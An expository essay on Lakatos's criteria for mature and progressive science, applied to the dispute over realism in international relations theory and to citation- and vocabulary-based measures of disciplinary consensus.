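A series of theories can pass both tests of progress and still be a collection of unrelated claims. Someone could add to Newton's theory an unrelated guess about where eels breed. If the guess were new and correct, the enlarged theory would have predicted a new fact, and the addition would count as progress. Philosophers call this the *tacking paradox*. To exclude such cases, Lakatos required that new auxiliary hypotheses come from the programme's positive heuristic.

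This requirement separates mature from immature science. Lakatos had already called a hypothesis ad hoc if it predicted nothing new, or if all its new predictions failed. He extended the term to successful hypotheses that belong to no plan. In a mature science, researchers anticipate new auxiliary theories as well as new facts, and a programme that lets them do this has *heuristic power*. They can then choose their next problem by following the plan instead of turning to the most embarrassing anomaly or the most urgent practical need. Lakatos thought this account incorporated Kuhn's idea of normal science into a theory of rational progress.

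Lakatos also uses this criterion to define a narrow category of immature sciences that are not pseudosciences. Their theories predict new facts, and some of the predictions come true, but no common idea connects one theory to the next.

Lakatos's example was social psychology. He wrote that its theorists make one empirical adjustment after another, and that the results are on the whole worthless, though statistical techniques may produce some "novel" predictions. He seems to have relied on two critics of psychology, Paul Meehl and David Lykken. Their criticism is thin evidence for condemning a field, since in a footnote he said only that most of the theorizing they condemned "may be" ad hoc in his new sense. He thought Marxism and Freudian theory had the opposite weakness. Each is unified and has a sketch of the auxiliary theories it will use, but its supporters devise the actual theories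 only after the facts are known. He asked what new fact Marxism had predicted since 1917.

The verdict on social psychology need not extend to the rest of psychology. *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan* (Gholson and Barker, 1985) applies Lakatos's scheme to research on learning. The hard core of one programme was that learners acquire links between stimulus and response through reinforcement, and that of the other was that they actively test hypotheses. Both programmes were well established by about 1930 and competed for most of the next half-century. Gholson and Barker argue that researchers ran critical experiments to decide between them and made rational progress. If so, this part of psychology had research programmes. But two lasting hard cores are weaker evidence of maturity than a planned sequence of models, since Marxism has a lasting core too.

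Metaxopoulos (1989), in *A Critical Consideration of the Lakatosian Concepts*, found the distinction between mature and immature science useful for writing history, especially the history of the change from medieval to seventeenth-century science. He also thought it could clarify how internal factors, such as evidence and argument, interact with external ones, such as religion or politics. Historians who follow Lakatos write "rational reconstructions", which explain scientists' choices as far as possible by their reasons. Metaxopoulos proposed to define maturity so that these histories could include external factors without giving up general criteria of rationality.

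This fits Lakatos's account well. When a plan sets the problems, a historian can explain much of the research without looking outside the science. Outside pressures can influence the choice of problems more when there is no plan. But external influence cannot be the test of immaturity, because a government can pay for work on a problem that scientists following the plan would have reached anyway.

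### What counts as a new fact

The simplest kind of novelty is *temporal novelty*, which a fact has if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. Anyone can check this from dates, but this standard makes the value of evidence depend on accidents of timing. Lakatos admitted that the same theories and evidence could form a progressive series in one order and a degenerating one in another.

Lakatos faced this difficulty in the case of hydrogen. Johann Balmer had published a formula for the lines in its spectrum in 1885, and in 1913 Bohr derived it from his theory. Lakatos counted Bohr's result as a new fact rather than an explanation of an old one, because it was about differences in energy between orbits and Balmer's formula was about the lines. This is too generous, because any theory that redescribes old data in its own terms would produce new facts by the same standard.

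Elie Zahar, one of Lakatos's followers, suggested a better answer in 1973, and John Worrall developed it. A fact is *use-novel* for a theory if the theory was built without using it, even if everyone already knew the fact. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit slowly turns in a way that Newton's theory could not fully explain. In 1915 Einstein derived the missing amount from general relativity without adjusting anything to fit. Bohr's case is mixed because he had Balmer's formula to guide him, but he calculated the constant in it from Planck's constant and the electron's charge and mass, and came within about 6 per cent of the measured value.

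Use-novelty is easier for fields that study the past to satisfy, and Lakatos used "prediction" to cover inferences about what has already happened. But judging use-novelty requires knowing how the theory was built. Einstein certainly had Mercury in mind, since he had tried an earlier version of his theory on it and got the wrong answer. His result still counts as use-novel because the final theory had no adjustable quantity that he could have set to match Mercury. Use-novelty is much harder to establish in a field where researchers choose among many possible variables after seeing the data.

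### Laudan's alternative: counting solved problems

Larry Laudan adopted Lakatos's idea of judging long-lived traditions but dropped the special demand for new predictions. Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, outlines the account Laudan gave in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). On this account, a research tradition gains credit for the empirical problems its theories solve, weighted by importance, and loses credit for anomalies and conceptual problems. A theory has a conceptual problem if it is vague, circular or inconsistent, or if it conflicts with another well-founded belief, including one about scientific method. A tradition progresses when its overall balance of credit increases.

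Laudan's traditions are also more flexible than Lakatos's programmes. Ideas can move in and out of a tradition's core, and a later theory may explain less than an earlier one. Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which is close to believing it, from pursuing it, which means working on it. A researcher can reasonably pursue a promising new tradition while accepting an older one.

This account gives no obvious boundary between mature and immature sciences, because traditions differ by degree in how many problems they solve. A field without a planned sequence of models can progress if its balance improves, so social psychologists who replaced one patched-up theory with another might be doing quite well. This result will appeal to anyone who thinks Lakatos modeled science too closely on physics, but it depends on being able to say what counts as a solved problem.

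Koertge thinks that Laudan cannot say what makes scientific standards for solving problems different from any others. For Laudan, a problem exists when someone believes that something is the case and feels that it needs explaining. Her example is a neighbour who thinks that little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why. Laudan also held that a theory can solve a problem whether or not it is true or well confirmed, so "all snow is pink" seems to solve the problem of what colour snow is. He could reply that a solution must meet the standards of the scientific community at the time. Koertge answers with two inmates of a madhouse who explain to each other's satisfaction why one of them is Napoleon, and so make progress by the standards of the madhouse.

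Laudan complained in *Philosophy of Progress* (1981) that his critics asked whether science ought to be as he described it, while he mainly wanted to know whether it is. This is a fair defence when the science described is physics or chemistry, where researchers largely agree on when a problem is solved. In a disputed field they often disagree, so each school would count a different number of solved problems. Lakatos's demand for successful new predictions is narrower, but it depends less on what a school already finds satisfying.

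### Maturity in the debate over realism

Scientific realists argue from the success of science to the truth of its theories. Laudan noticed that they use the word "mature" in each of their main claims. They say that theories in a mature science are approximately true and get closer to the truth, that the terms in these theories refer to real things, and that later theories preserve earlier ones.

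Without the restriction, the argument faces two kinds of counterexample. Lu's *Handout of Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism"* notes that early chemical theories of atoms were unsuccessful even though they referred to something real. There were also successful theories about things that do not exist, such as phlogiston. Realists can dismiss many of these counterexamples as immature science, but they then need a definition of maturity that avoids the circularity Krajewski conceded.

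Worrall tried to avoid this in 1989 by defining a mature science as one with theories that make novel predictions, meaning that they predict general types of phenomena that nobody wrote into them. Stathis Psillos proposed in 1999 that a discipline takes off when it has a body of well-entrenched background beliefs, which define its domain and limit what new theories researchers can propose. Neither definition mentions truth or the survival of earlier theories, so both escape the simple charge of circularity. Watkins's theologian would pass Psillos's test, but Psillos also expected a successful theory to make novel predictions.

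The restriction is not circular, because it admits a case that a definition designed merely to protect realism would exclude. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel explained light as waves in an ether, a medium that was supposed to fill all space. Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that if Fresnel was right, a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a small disc. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Fresnel's optics was therefore mature by Worrall's definition, even though the ether does not exist.

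Realists have had to answer this case differently. Worrall argued that Fresnel's equations survived in Maxwell's later theory, even though the ether did not. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers 2013) describes a more general strategy, in which realists identify the parts of a false theory that produced its success and argue that those parts were approximately true. If they choose the parts by what later scientists kept, the circularity returns at this step. Vickers therefore considers a recipe for identifying in advance at least some of the parts that contribute to a theory's success and some that don't.

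### Whether the verdict comes only in hindsight

Feyerabend raised a similar objection to Lakatos's whole method in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume. Lakatos lets researchers wait for a degenerating programme to recover, and Feyerabend asked why they should not then wait a little longer. Without a time limit, the standard never requires anyone to abandon a programme, but with one, researchers may have to abandon a programme just before it recovers. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos had kept his standards only as "a verbal ornament".

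Lakatos's own cases support the objection. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an exception. Some chemists spent decades improving their methods of purification to remove such exceptions, and in 1860 Jean Stas gave up and declared the theory without foundation. Stas had no way of knowing that atoms of one element can differ in weight while behaving alike in chemical reactions, which Ernest Rutherford's school discovered about fifty years later. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds, with weights of about 35 and 37. Frederick Soddy compared the careful old measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

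A programme can also stagnate and then become progressive again. Gholson and Barker report that relativity theory was strongly progressive soon after 1905, stagnated in the 1940s and 1950s, and revived when radio astronomers discovered objects such as pulsars and quasars. Lakatos was unsure even about Enrico Fermi's theory of the neutrino, a particle Pauli had proposed to save the conservation of energy. He doubted whether that programme was progressive between 1936 and 1950, and thought it was still unclear whether it had been progressive since.

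Lakatos accepted most of what follows from this. He denied that there is any "instant rationality" in science, and allowed researchers to stay with a degenerating programme if they accept the risk. So Feyerabend is right that the method does not determine when they should give up. But they can still use it to describe how a programme has done so far, just as a company's accounts record past losses without settling whether to sell the shares.

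The objection is weaker against the criterion of maturity, because a plan has to exist before the results. Newton's colleagues could have said in advance that his model would have to treat the planets as balls instead of points. Researchers in a disputed field could likewise write down which simplifications they expect to remove next, what errors those simplifications should cause until then, and what they expect to find afterwards. Others could then see whether there was a plan without waiting a century, and could compare later changes with it.

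Lakatos's histories do not quite meet this standard. He called them rational reconstructions and admitted that they depart from what happened. Prout, for instance, denied that his law had exceptions and gave chlorine a weight of exactly 36, so he was not knowingly defying them. Lakatos also says that Newton "no doubt" foresaw his later models, which is plausible but isn't documentary evidence. His examples help explain what a plan is, but they are weaker evidence that every mature science has had one.

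A young field with a clear plan but no confirmed predictions is still hard to judge except in hindsight. Lakatos wanted to shelter such a programme from powerful rivals for a while. He allowed that some people might call this period "prescientific" and recognise the programme as science only once it produced genuinely new facts, though that recognition would have to be retroactive.

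## The dispute over progress in international relations theory

Scholars of international relations applied Lakatos's criterion to an ongoing dispute in their own field, whereas Lakatos had tested it mainly on disputes in physics and chemistry that had ended long before. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, Vasquez (1997) argued that research in realism, the field's leading school, was degenerating. The *American Political Science Review* printed five replies in the same issue. Vasquez used Lakatos's standards because they were more widely accepted in the field than any others, and because the scholars he meant to criticise accepted them too.

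### Realism and the balancing of power

Realism in international relations, which is unrelated to the scientific realism of the previous section, is the view that states are the most important actors in world politics, that politics between states differs sharply from politics within them, and that states struggle with one another for power. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz tried to explain why this struggle follows a pattern. No government stands above the states, a condition that scholars call anarchy, so each state has to protect itself. When one state grows dangerously strong, the others should *balance* against it by arming themselves or forming alliances. They could instead *bandwagon*, or join the stronger side, but Waltz thought this risky because the strongest state might later threaten its partners' survival. He claimed that balancing prevails wherever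 there is anarchy and states want to survive, but not that it keeps the peace, since states sometimes have to fight to restore a balance.

### The charge of degeneration

Vasquez made four criticisms of the research that grew out of this proposition. The first was that the theory kept changing. Stephen Walt found in 1987 that states balance against threats rather than power as such. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in 1990 that when there are several great powers, states may leave others to stop a rising one ("buck-passing") or tie themselves to reckless allies ("chain-ganging"). In 1994 Randall Schweller argued that bandwagoning is more common than balancing, because states often side with the strong in the hope of gain. All of them presented their work as an improvement to realism.

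The second complaint was that nobody would say which version of realism was the true one, the one whose failure would count against the school. Suppose that a state can only oppose a rising power, join it, or leave others to oppose it. If three versions of realism each predict a different one of these responses, one version will be right whatever the state does. Vasquez compared this to a bet on the terms "Heads, I win; tails, you lose". He accepted that any single version could fail a test, but worried that the school as a whole could not.

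Vasquez also complained that realists added auxiliary propositions much faster than anyone could test them, and that the research had produced few strong findings. His best evidence for the lack of strong findings came from the historian Paul Schroeder, who studied how European states dealt with threats between 1648 and 1945. Some balanced, but others hid, joined the stronger side, or tried to "transcend" the problem. Even against Napoleon, where balancing should have been easiest to find, Schroeder thought the main responses were hiding and joining the stronger side. Many states that resisted France had no choice, because France kept attacking them.

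Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman answered Schroeder in 1995. They conceded that his evidence was a problem for Waltz's own theory, but said it left the wider realist approach unharmed, because a self-interested state under anarchy might resort to bandwagoning, hiding or even transcending. As Vasquez read them, only a state that acted out of regard for others would count as contrary evidence. He thought their reply best illustrated how far realist research had degenerated.

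### Balance of threat, step by step

Walt's revision is the clearest of these repairs to assess with Lakatos's test. Waltz's original theory predicts that states will ally against the most powerful state. Walt looked mainly at alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 and found that states often did not do this. The Cold War was also a problem for the theory, because states kept joining the American side even though it was much stronger than the Soviet side. Walt concluded that states respond to threat, which depends not only on how powerful another state is but also on how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. He called this a refinement of Waltz's theory.

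A refinement is theoretically progressive if it predicts something beyond the facts that prompted it. Vasquez's claim that Walt's refinement predicted nothing new is too strong. He was right that the Middle Eastern alliances could not count in its favour, since Walt had used them to build the theory. But the theory also makes predictions about other cases, such as that the nearer of two equally strong and equally hostile states should provoke more opposition. Walt had already applied it to Southwest Asia in a 1988 article, which he cited in his reply and which Vasquez had not discussed.

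Lakatos also wanted the new fact to be unexpected, and Vasquez has a better case on this point. Vasquez wrote that scholars hardly need realism to know that states oppose threats to themselves. One could answer that Walt's theory rules out an alliance against a strong state that threatens nobody, while Waltz's requires one. That difference is real, but it would be unexpected mainly to realists.

Balance-of-threat theory holds that states form alliances against the states they find most threatening. Whether observation has confirmed the theory depends on how researchers measure threat. They can estimate distance and military strength before an alliance forms, but intentions are harder to estimate. If a scholar infers that a state felt threatened from the fact that it joined an alliance, the theory becomes impossible to refute.

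Vasquez left out Lakatos's last requirement, that a new hypothesis should come from the programme's plan. Newton knew from the start that he would have to stop treating planets as points. By contrast, the phrase "balance of threat" does not appear in Waltz's book, and according to Vasquez it appeared nowhere else before Walt introduced it along with his findings. Walt's theory seems to have done somewhat better on prediction than Vasquez allowed. It did worse on planning, which Lakatos thought was the mark of a mature science.

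### Three defences that do not fit together

Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, accepted Lakatos's criteria but said that Vasquez had misstated them. They also accused him of confusing the whole programme with one proposition, that balancing is a common foreign policy. On their view, this proposition belongs to the protective belt, so refuting it would leave the core intact.

In *The Progressive Power of Realism*, Walt (1997) rejected Lakatos's model as a standard for judging theories. He pointed out that most historians and philosophers of science had abandoned it, and that Vasquez's reading of it would justify discarding most, if not all, social science theory. This worry is reasonable, because a standard that almost no theory meets can't help us choose between theories. But Vasquez also demanded that anyone who changes a theory to fit awkward evidence test the new version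 on different evidence, and that demand is sound whether or not we accept Lakatos's model.

Walt also argued that Vasquez had mistaken healthy disagreement among realists for decay. He has a point, since he and Schweller contradict each other and each could turn out to be wrong. Their disagreement is harmless as long as each concedes when his own version fails. It becomes the rigged bet Vasquez described only when someone counts whichever version succeeds as a success for realism.

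In *Evaluating Theories*, Waltz (1997) objected that Vasquez had put all realists in one paradigm, although traditional realists and structural realists (neorealists such as Waltz, who begin from anarchy) start from different assumptions. He also denied that observed facts can falsify a theory simply by contradicting its predictions, because what counts as a fact depends partly on theory. For Waltz, the final test of a theory is whether it explains, not whether it predicts. Lakatos would have accepted Waltz's view of facts but kept prediction as a test. Without that test, little stops a scholar from explaining every alliance after it has formed.

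The defenders of realism disagreed about what they were defending. Walt wanted credit for the range and diversity of the realist tradition, while Waltz wanted Vasquez to stop treating that tradition as one thing. If realism is a broad family of theories, the failure of balancing does little to undermine it, but its shared assumptions are then so general that almost any selfish act by a state is consistent with them. If Waltz's theory stands alone, critics can't say that every outcome is counted as support for it, but Walt's and Schweller's work can't be used to defend it against Schroeder's evidence.

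Vasquez did not settle the matter either. He took realism's shared assumptions from Hans Morgenthau's *Politics among Nations* (1948), but balancing is not one of the three he lists. He still treated it as central because realists had long been concerned with it and because Waltz made it a law. He admitted that, strictly, his evidence counted only against the research on balancing. He left readers to decide whether to stop there or take that failure as a sign of something wrong with realism as a whole, and where to place their "research bets".

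Scholars also disagree about what Waltz claimed. A later post on Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, argues that in his theory the structure of the international system only "shapes and shoves" what states do, as one influence among several. But Vasquez quoted the sentence in which Waltz says that balancing prevails wherever his two conditions hold, which sounds much more like a law. Waltz's writing supports both readings. On the first, Walt's theory is an ordinary extension of Waltz's rather than the refutation Vasquez took it to be.

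In international relations, a critic had to decide what a programme's core was before judging whether its defenders were protecting that core honestly, and the first decision largely determined the judgment. Lakatos did not have this problem with Newton, because nobody seriously disputed that the laws of motion and gravitation were the core of Newton's programme.

### Liberalism and the 2003 volume

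Elman and Elman later edited a book in which specialists applied Lakatos's criteria to the field's main research programmes, including theories of international institutions and several kinds of realism and liberalism. Andrew Moravcsik made the book's case for liberalism in *Liberal International Relations Theory* (Moravcsik, 2003), which gave it three core assumptions. The first is that individuals and private groups are the basic actors in world politics. The second is that each state represents some part of its society, and that part's preferences set the state's goals. The third is that what states do depends more on how their preferences fit together than on how much power each has.

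The core alone predicts very little, so Moravcsik added three families of theory that trace preferences to ideas about national identity and legitimate government, to economic interests, and to the institutions that determine whose preferences count. The third family includes the best-known result in this area, that democracies rarely if ever fight one another. If most people lose from a war, a government that answers to most people should be slower to start one. By the same reasoning, rulers who can shift the losses onto others should be more aggressive.

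Moravcsik judged these theories by several definitions of novelty and found liberalism progressive on all of them. He thought the most useful was "background theory novelty", by which a fact counts as new if the rival theory does not predict it. His example was nationalism in Europe after the Cold War. The realist John Mearsheimer had argued that nationalism is a secondary force with largely international causes, so Moravcsik took realism to predict that violent nationalism would be as much of a problem in Western Europe as in Central and Eastern Europe. He took liberalism to predict that it would be worse in the east. The events of the 1990s fit the liberal prediction better. This definition has an advantage over judging novelty by when a fact was discovered, because it requires scholars to compare two theories on the same question.

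The difficulty of identifying a programme's core remains, though. Moravcsik argued that realism had recently degenerated by borrowing ideas that no plausible realist core allows. One of his examples was Jack Snyder's 1991 book on empires, which explains reckless expansion as the result of bargains among domestic groups that each profit from part of it. People often call Snyder a realist, but Moravcsik classified the argument as liberal, so a book that might have counted as a success for realism counted as one for liberalism. He had also formulated the liberal core himself in the 1990s, then credited it with many findings by people who had never adopted it. Someone who identifies a core after the research is done can credit it with the successes and leave out the failures.

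Moravcsik's own theory had done well by Lakatos's criteria, but he admitted "very reluctantly" that they have limits in this field. Lakatos imagined a few research programmes competing until the one with the widest scope wins. Moravcsik saw no reason why only that one should be useful. Realism might explain some kinds of event and liberalism others, and the best account of a particular war might combine them. He thought this was closer to Laudan's view of science, and said that most of the other contributors were also sceptical of applying Lakatos strictly. The publisher's summary of Elman and Elman, *Progress in International Relations Theory* (2003), likewise reports that the chapters reveal both strengths and limits in the criteria. In a passage quoted on the website E-IR, Waltz instead praised Lakatos for demolishing the notion "that one can test theories by pitting them against facts".

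Abe (2010), in *Beyond Lakatos*, argued that nearly everyone in these debates had taken too thin a notion of progress from a single philosopher, Lakatos. Lakatos expected a better theory to keep the successes of the one it replaces, but Abe doubted that theories in international relations replace one another so neatly. He also thought that scholars had misread Lakatos as offering a way to choose between current theories, when Lakatos meant only to judge their records in hindsight. This reading of Lakatos is fair, and it explains why the 1997 debate could not end in a decision. Vasquez himself proposed in the 2003 volume that scholars judge theories by several frameworks instead of one.

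### Giving up the schools

Some scholars concluded that the schools themselves were the problem. David Lake, in *Why "isms" Are Evil* (2011), compared them to academic sects. He argued that their members mistake a tradition for a theory, reward the most extreme statement of it, and study mainly the cases that suit it. He wanted scholars to work on narrower theories of particular problems, using a common vocabulary of interests, interactions and institutions. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask whether realism is progressing, because a tradition like realism cannot make predictions.

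Mearsheimer and Walt worried about what would replace the schools. In *Leaving Theory Behind* (2013), they argued that the field was turning to simplistic hypothesis testing, in which researchers look for correlations in large datasets without thinking hard about causes. Without a good theory, they said, researchers choose the wrong variables and measure them badly, so their results do not build cumulative knowledge. They defended theory on every scale, including the narrower kind Lake wanted, so they and Lake were closer than their titles suggest. They disagreed about whether large traditions help or hinder people in developing good theories.

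Many scholars in the United States now decline to pick a theoretical school. *Disciplinary Divides and Convergences* (Aydın and Dizdaroğlu, 2026) reports on the 2022–23 round of TRIP, a long-running survey, with 979 respondents in the United States and 176 in Turkey.

| Approach to the study of international relations | United States | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use a paradigm | 42.4% | 11.9% |
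| Constructivist | 18.3% | 27.3% |
| Realist | 14.8% | 30.1% |

(Constructivists hold that shared ideas and identities shape what states want.) The Turkish figures show that the retreat from schools of thought has not happened across the whole field. Aydın and Dizdaroğlu suggest that teaching in Turkey still centres on the classical traditions. They also warn that their samples may not represent Turkey or the United States. About 18 per cent of the American scholars who received the survey completed it, whereas TRIP's *Faculty Surveys* page gives a response rate of nearly 47 per cent for 2004. Comparisons over time therefore need care.

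School labels may matter less than they seem to. Maliniak, Oakes, Peterson and colleagues (2011) built a database of every article in twelve leading journals since 1980 for *International Relations in the US Academy*. They found that most of this research does not argue from any of the major schools, although American scholars teach their students that these schools define and divide the field. *The Myth of the Eclectic IR Scholar* (2023) found that scholars who claim no school are not very different from those who do.

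Loyalty to a school may also have political causes, which Lakatos did not have in mind. Rathbun (2012), in *Politics and Paradigm Preferences*, found that realists are the most conservative scholars in the field and liberals are further to the left. The connection between politics and school was weaker among positivists, who think the methods of natural science can be used to study society. In the survey that Aydın and Dizdaroğlu report, 68.5 per cent of the American respondents described their work as positivist. They agree more about what kind of science they are doing than about which theory of world politics to believe.

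## How agreement within a field is measured

Surveys like TRIP ask scholars which school they belong to, but members of different schools may still accept the same results. Researchers have also looked for agreement in textbooks, reviews of grant proposals, reference lists and the wording of abstracts. Many of them were testing the hypothesis that complex subjects make agreement harder. This hypothesis, known as the hierarchy of the sciences, goes back to the nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte. In the version Fanelli and Glänzel tested, the physical sciences come first, then biology, then the social sciences.

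### Core and frontier

In 1983 the sociologist Stephen Cole argued that people who ranked the sciences had failed to distinguish a field's *research core*, the settled results it teaches, from its *research frontier*, the new claims still competing for acceptance. Researchers will eventually contradict or forget most of the claims at the frontier. Cole agreed that physics has a larger and firmer core than sociology, as the consistency of its university textbooks shows. To study the frontier, he looked at citations and at how much researchers agreed when judging new work and research proposals. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) reports that he found few differences between disciplines from opposite ends of the ranking.

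If Cole was right, open argument is a poor sign of immaturity, because physicists argue about new work roughly as much as sociologists do. It would be more useful to ask how many of a field's new claims eventually enter its core. In 1994 Cole asked why so few do in the social sciences, and *Hard science, soft science* (Shapin 2022) describes his two answers. One is that social phenomena change over time, and the other is that ideology and interests influence social scientists' judgements more than natural scientists'. If the main reason is that social phenomena change, sociology is soft rather than immature, and sociologists can do little about it.

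Cole's comparison can miss a difference between fields because reviewers of grant proposals have to guess whether unfinished work will succeed. Two physicists may guess differently and still agree on which result would show who was right. Two sociologists may disagree about that as well, yet their scores could differ by the same amount as the physicists' scores.

### Whether discovery produces agreement

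Kuhn thought agreement makes rapid discovery possible. The sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1994 that discovery also produces agreement, and that research technology starts the process. An astronomer with a better telescope can find objects nobody has seen, and colleagues will reward this more than another contribution to an old argument. So researchers stop contesting earlier results and move on to new ones, and a consensus forms around the earlier work. Collins thought the social sciences had failed to progress this way because, as Shapin puts it, they lack "hardware" that creates new phenomena to study.

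Collins's explanation fits the history of electricity quite well. The Leyden jar gave electricians a striking new effect to investigate, and they later kept making discoveries while the dispute over Symmer's two fluids remained unsettled. But the explanation also makes agreement less reassuring, because researchers who leave an old result alone to win more credit elsewhere may never have checked it properly.

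Research on working memory is a harder case for Collins. Cognitive neuroscientists have brain scanners, which are among the most advanced research tools, yet they still use one term for three different processes. Collins could reply that scanners have mostly produced new measurements of familiar abilities rather than new phenomena. He would then need a way to distinguish new measurements from new phenomena that doesn't depend on whether agreement followed.

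### The age of references

If researchers in a field build quickly on one another's results, they should mostly cite recent work. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, proposed a simple measure of this in 1970:

Price's index = 100 × (references to work from the previous five years) / (all references).

Shapin reports that Price's index could reach 60 to 70 for papers in physics and biochemistry. It was about 40 to 45 for American sociology journals, 20 to 30 for psychology journals, and 17 to 20 for history and archaeology. *Isis*, the leading journal in Price's own subject, scored 8. Price thought the index matched people's intuitions about hard and soft science very well, although it ranked psychology well below sociology, which most people would not do.

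The index also depends on how fast a literature is growing. Suppose that researchers cite old and new papers evenly, with no preference for either. If the literature grows continuously at a rate g per year, the share of it that is less than five years old is

1 − e^(−5g).

At 10 per cent growth this comes to 39 per cent, so the field would have an index of 39 even if its members had no preference for recent work. At 5 per cent growth the index would be 22. American sociology's index of 40 to 45 therefore shows little preference for recent work if its literature was growing by 10 per cent a year, but a strong preference if it was growing by 5 per cent.

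Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Lorraine Dietrich later showed, according to Evans and colleagues, that Price's results came from differences in growth rather than from faster discovery. The formula suggests that growth would have to be very fast to explain the highest scores. If papers of all ages are equally likely to be cited, an index of 65 requires growth of 21 per cent a year, whereas Price estimated that science as a whole doubled every ten to fifteen years, which is about 5 to 7 per cent a year. But a new speciality can grow much faster than science as a whole, so comparing two fields by this index requires knowing their growth rates.

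### Shared references and the position of biology

Fanelli and Glänzel combined Price's index with several other measures. They sampled 28,893 papers in 12 disciplines, all from January 2012 or a journal's first issue of that year. The measures included each paper's length, its number of authors, the share of books among its references and how often its abstract used "I" or "we". They expected, for example, that authors in a field with little agreement would write longer papers and cite more books because they have to explain and defend their approach.

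Fanelli and Glänzel also counted the references that papers shared, which is perhaps the most direct evidence of a common background. The papers came out at almost the same time, so their authors could hardly have copied references from one another. Suppose one paper shares three references with each of two other papers, and another shares one reference with each of six. Both have six matches, but the first belongs to a small group that draws on the same literature, while the second has a little in common with many papers. Fanelli and Glänzel expected the first pattern in fields with more agreement.

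One study tested whether the sciences form a hierarchy by comparing biology with the physical and social sciences. If there is a hierarchy, biology should fall between them. If the only divide is between the study of nature and the study of people, biology should look like physics. If there is no order, biology could fall anywhere. On nearly every measure it fell in between, and molecular biology and biochemistry were closer to physics than ecology and zoology were. Papers in the physical sciences shared many references with a few other papers. Social science papers overlapped with more papers but had fewer references in common with each.

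Some results did not fit the hierarchy. The average number of authors was highest in molecular biology and biochemistry, not in the physical sciences. The networks of shared references were least coherent in psychiatry and psychology, although the hierarchy would put general social science last. Price's index, long the standard measure of hardness, was among the weakest predictors of a field's position when Fanelli and Glänzel put all the measures into one statistical model.

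One objection is that sociologists might write long papers and cite books merely out of custom. Fanelli and Glänzel reply that no individual controls how references cluster across a whole field, and that if research habits were arbitrary, most disciplines would have copied the look of astrophysics because of its prestige. The first reply is fairly weak, because English grammar is a convention that no individual controls. The second is better, though a sociologist could copy the equations in an astrophysics paper more easily than find a literature that all sociologists start from. The results are good evidence that the disciplines differ by degree, but weaker evidence that complexity is the reason.

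### How often hypotheses succeed

Fanelli's earlier study, *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2010), looked at what researchers concluded instead of what they cited. He searched more than 10,000 journals for papers that said they had tested a hypothesis, and recorded whether each paper reported at least partial support for it. He reasoned that researchers have more freedom to find what they expect where theories and methods are loose, so softer fields should report more supported hypotheses.

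Of the 2,434 papers, 84 per cent reported support for a hypothesis they tested, ranging from 70.2 per cent in space science to 91.5 per cent in psychology and psychiatry. Allowing for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were about five times higher in psychology and psychiatry than in space science. The direction of this difference is more striking because studies in the physical sciences usually have less noisy data, which should make them better at detecting a real effect.

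The ranking was again imperfect, since physics and chemistry had more positive results than general social science. In applied disciplines, such as engineering and clinical medicine, the hierarchy disappeared because positive results were common in all of them. Fanelli's statistical models explained at most about 5 per cent of the variation between papers. He classified the papers himself, knowing which field each came from, although an assistant with only basic instructions agreed with him on 18 out of 20.

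A high success rate can have causes other than bias. Psychologists might choose hypotheses they already have good reason to believe, leave their failures unpublished, or use the phrase "test the hypothesis" mainly when the test succeeds. Fanelli could not separate these explanations. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about agreement. It is better evidence about how firmly a field's methods constrain its members' conclusions, and in that respect a success rate of nine in ten needs explaining.

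### Measuring agreement from words

Evans and colleagues measured agreement from the vocabulary of titles and abstracts. They reasoned that researchers who share questions and methods will keep using the same words, while rival schools will each use different ones. They took a 5 per cent sample of articles published from 1991 to 2011 in eight disciplines, 167,959 in all, and divided it into seven three-year periods.

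Their measure of consensus uses entropy, which is high when a text spreads its words evenly over its vocabulary and low when it concentrates on a few. If p is the share of the text that a given word makes up, and V is the number of different words, then

H = −Σ p log p, and consensus = 1 − H / log V.

Dividing the entropy H by log V, its highest possible value with V different words, gives a number from 0 to 1, and consensus is 1 minus that number. For example, if a field's abstracts contain 100 words in total but only four different ones, and each appears 25 times, H equals log 4 and consensus is 0. If one word instead appears 70 times and the other three appear 10 times each, H is 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.36, using logarithms to base 2. Log 4 is 2, so consensus is 1 − 1.36/2, or 0.32.

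For rapid discovery, they compared the vocabulary of each period with that of the one before:

rapid discovery = 1 − (words found in both periods) / √(V₁ × V₂).

If each period has 100 different words and the two share 55, the score is 0.45. A third measure, stability, compares how often each word appears in the two periods, so the most common words count most. A field with a firm core and a busy frontier should score highly on all three, because its central terms persist while many minor ones come and go. Evans and colleagues suggest that a field with high consensus in two successive periods but low stability between them may have changed paradigms.

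The disciplines ranked in the expected order on consensus: physics, chemistry, mathematics, biology, economics, psychology, and then sociology and political science. Economics scored higher than expected on stability, above biology and nearly as high as mathematics. Evans and colleagues suggest this may be because economists increasingly rely on mathematical models. The ranking on rapid discovery differed most from the usual order. Chemistry scored highest, biology scored above physics, and sociology and political science changed their vocabulary faster than economics and psychology.

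Across the eight disciplines, those with more consensus also had more rapid discovery, as Kuhn and Collins would expect. But much of this relationship comes from the difference between the natural and social sciences. Among the four social sciences it was reversed, since the two with the least consensus had the most turnover.

Some of that turnover may not reflect discovery. A chemist who makes a new compound has to name it, which adds a word to the literature whether or not the compound matters. In the last period, the chemistry sample had about 36,000 different words and the physics sample about 27,000, although the physics sample was longer. In *Measuring paradigmaticness*, a set of slides for a Princeton reading group, Kindel (2019) asks whether "discovery" means the same thing in the physical and social sciences.

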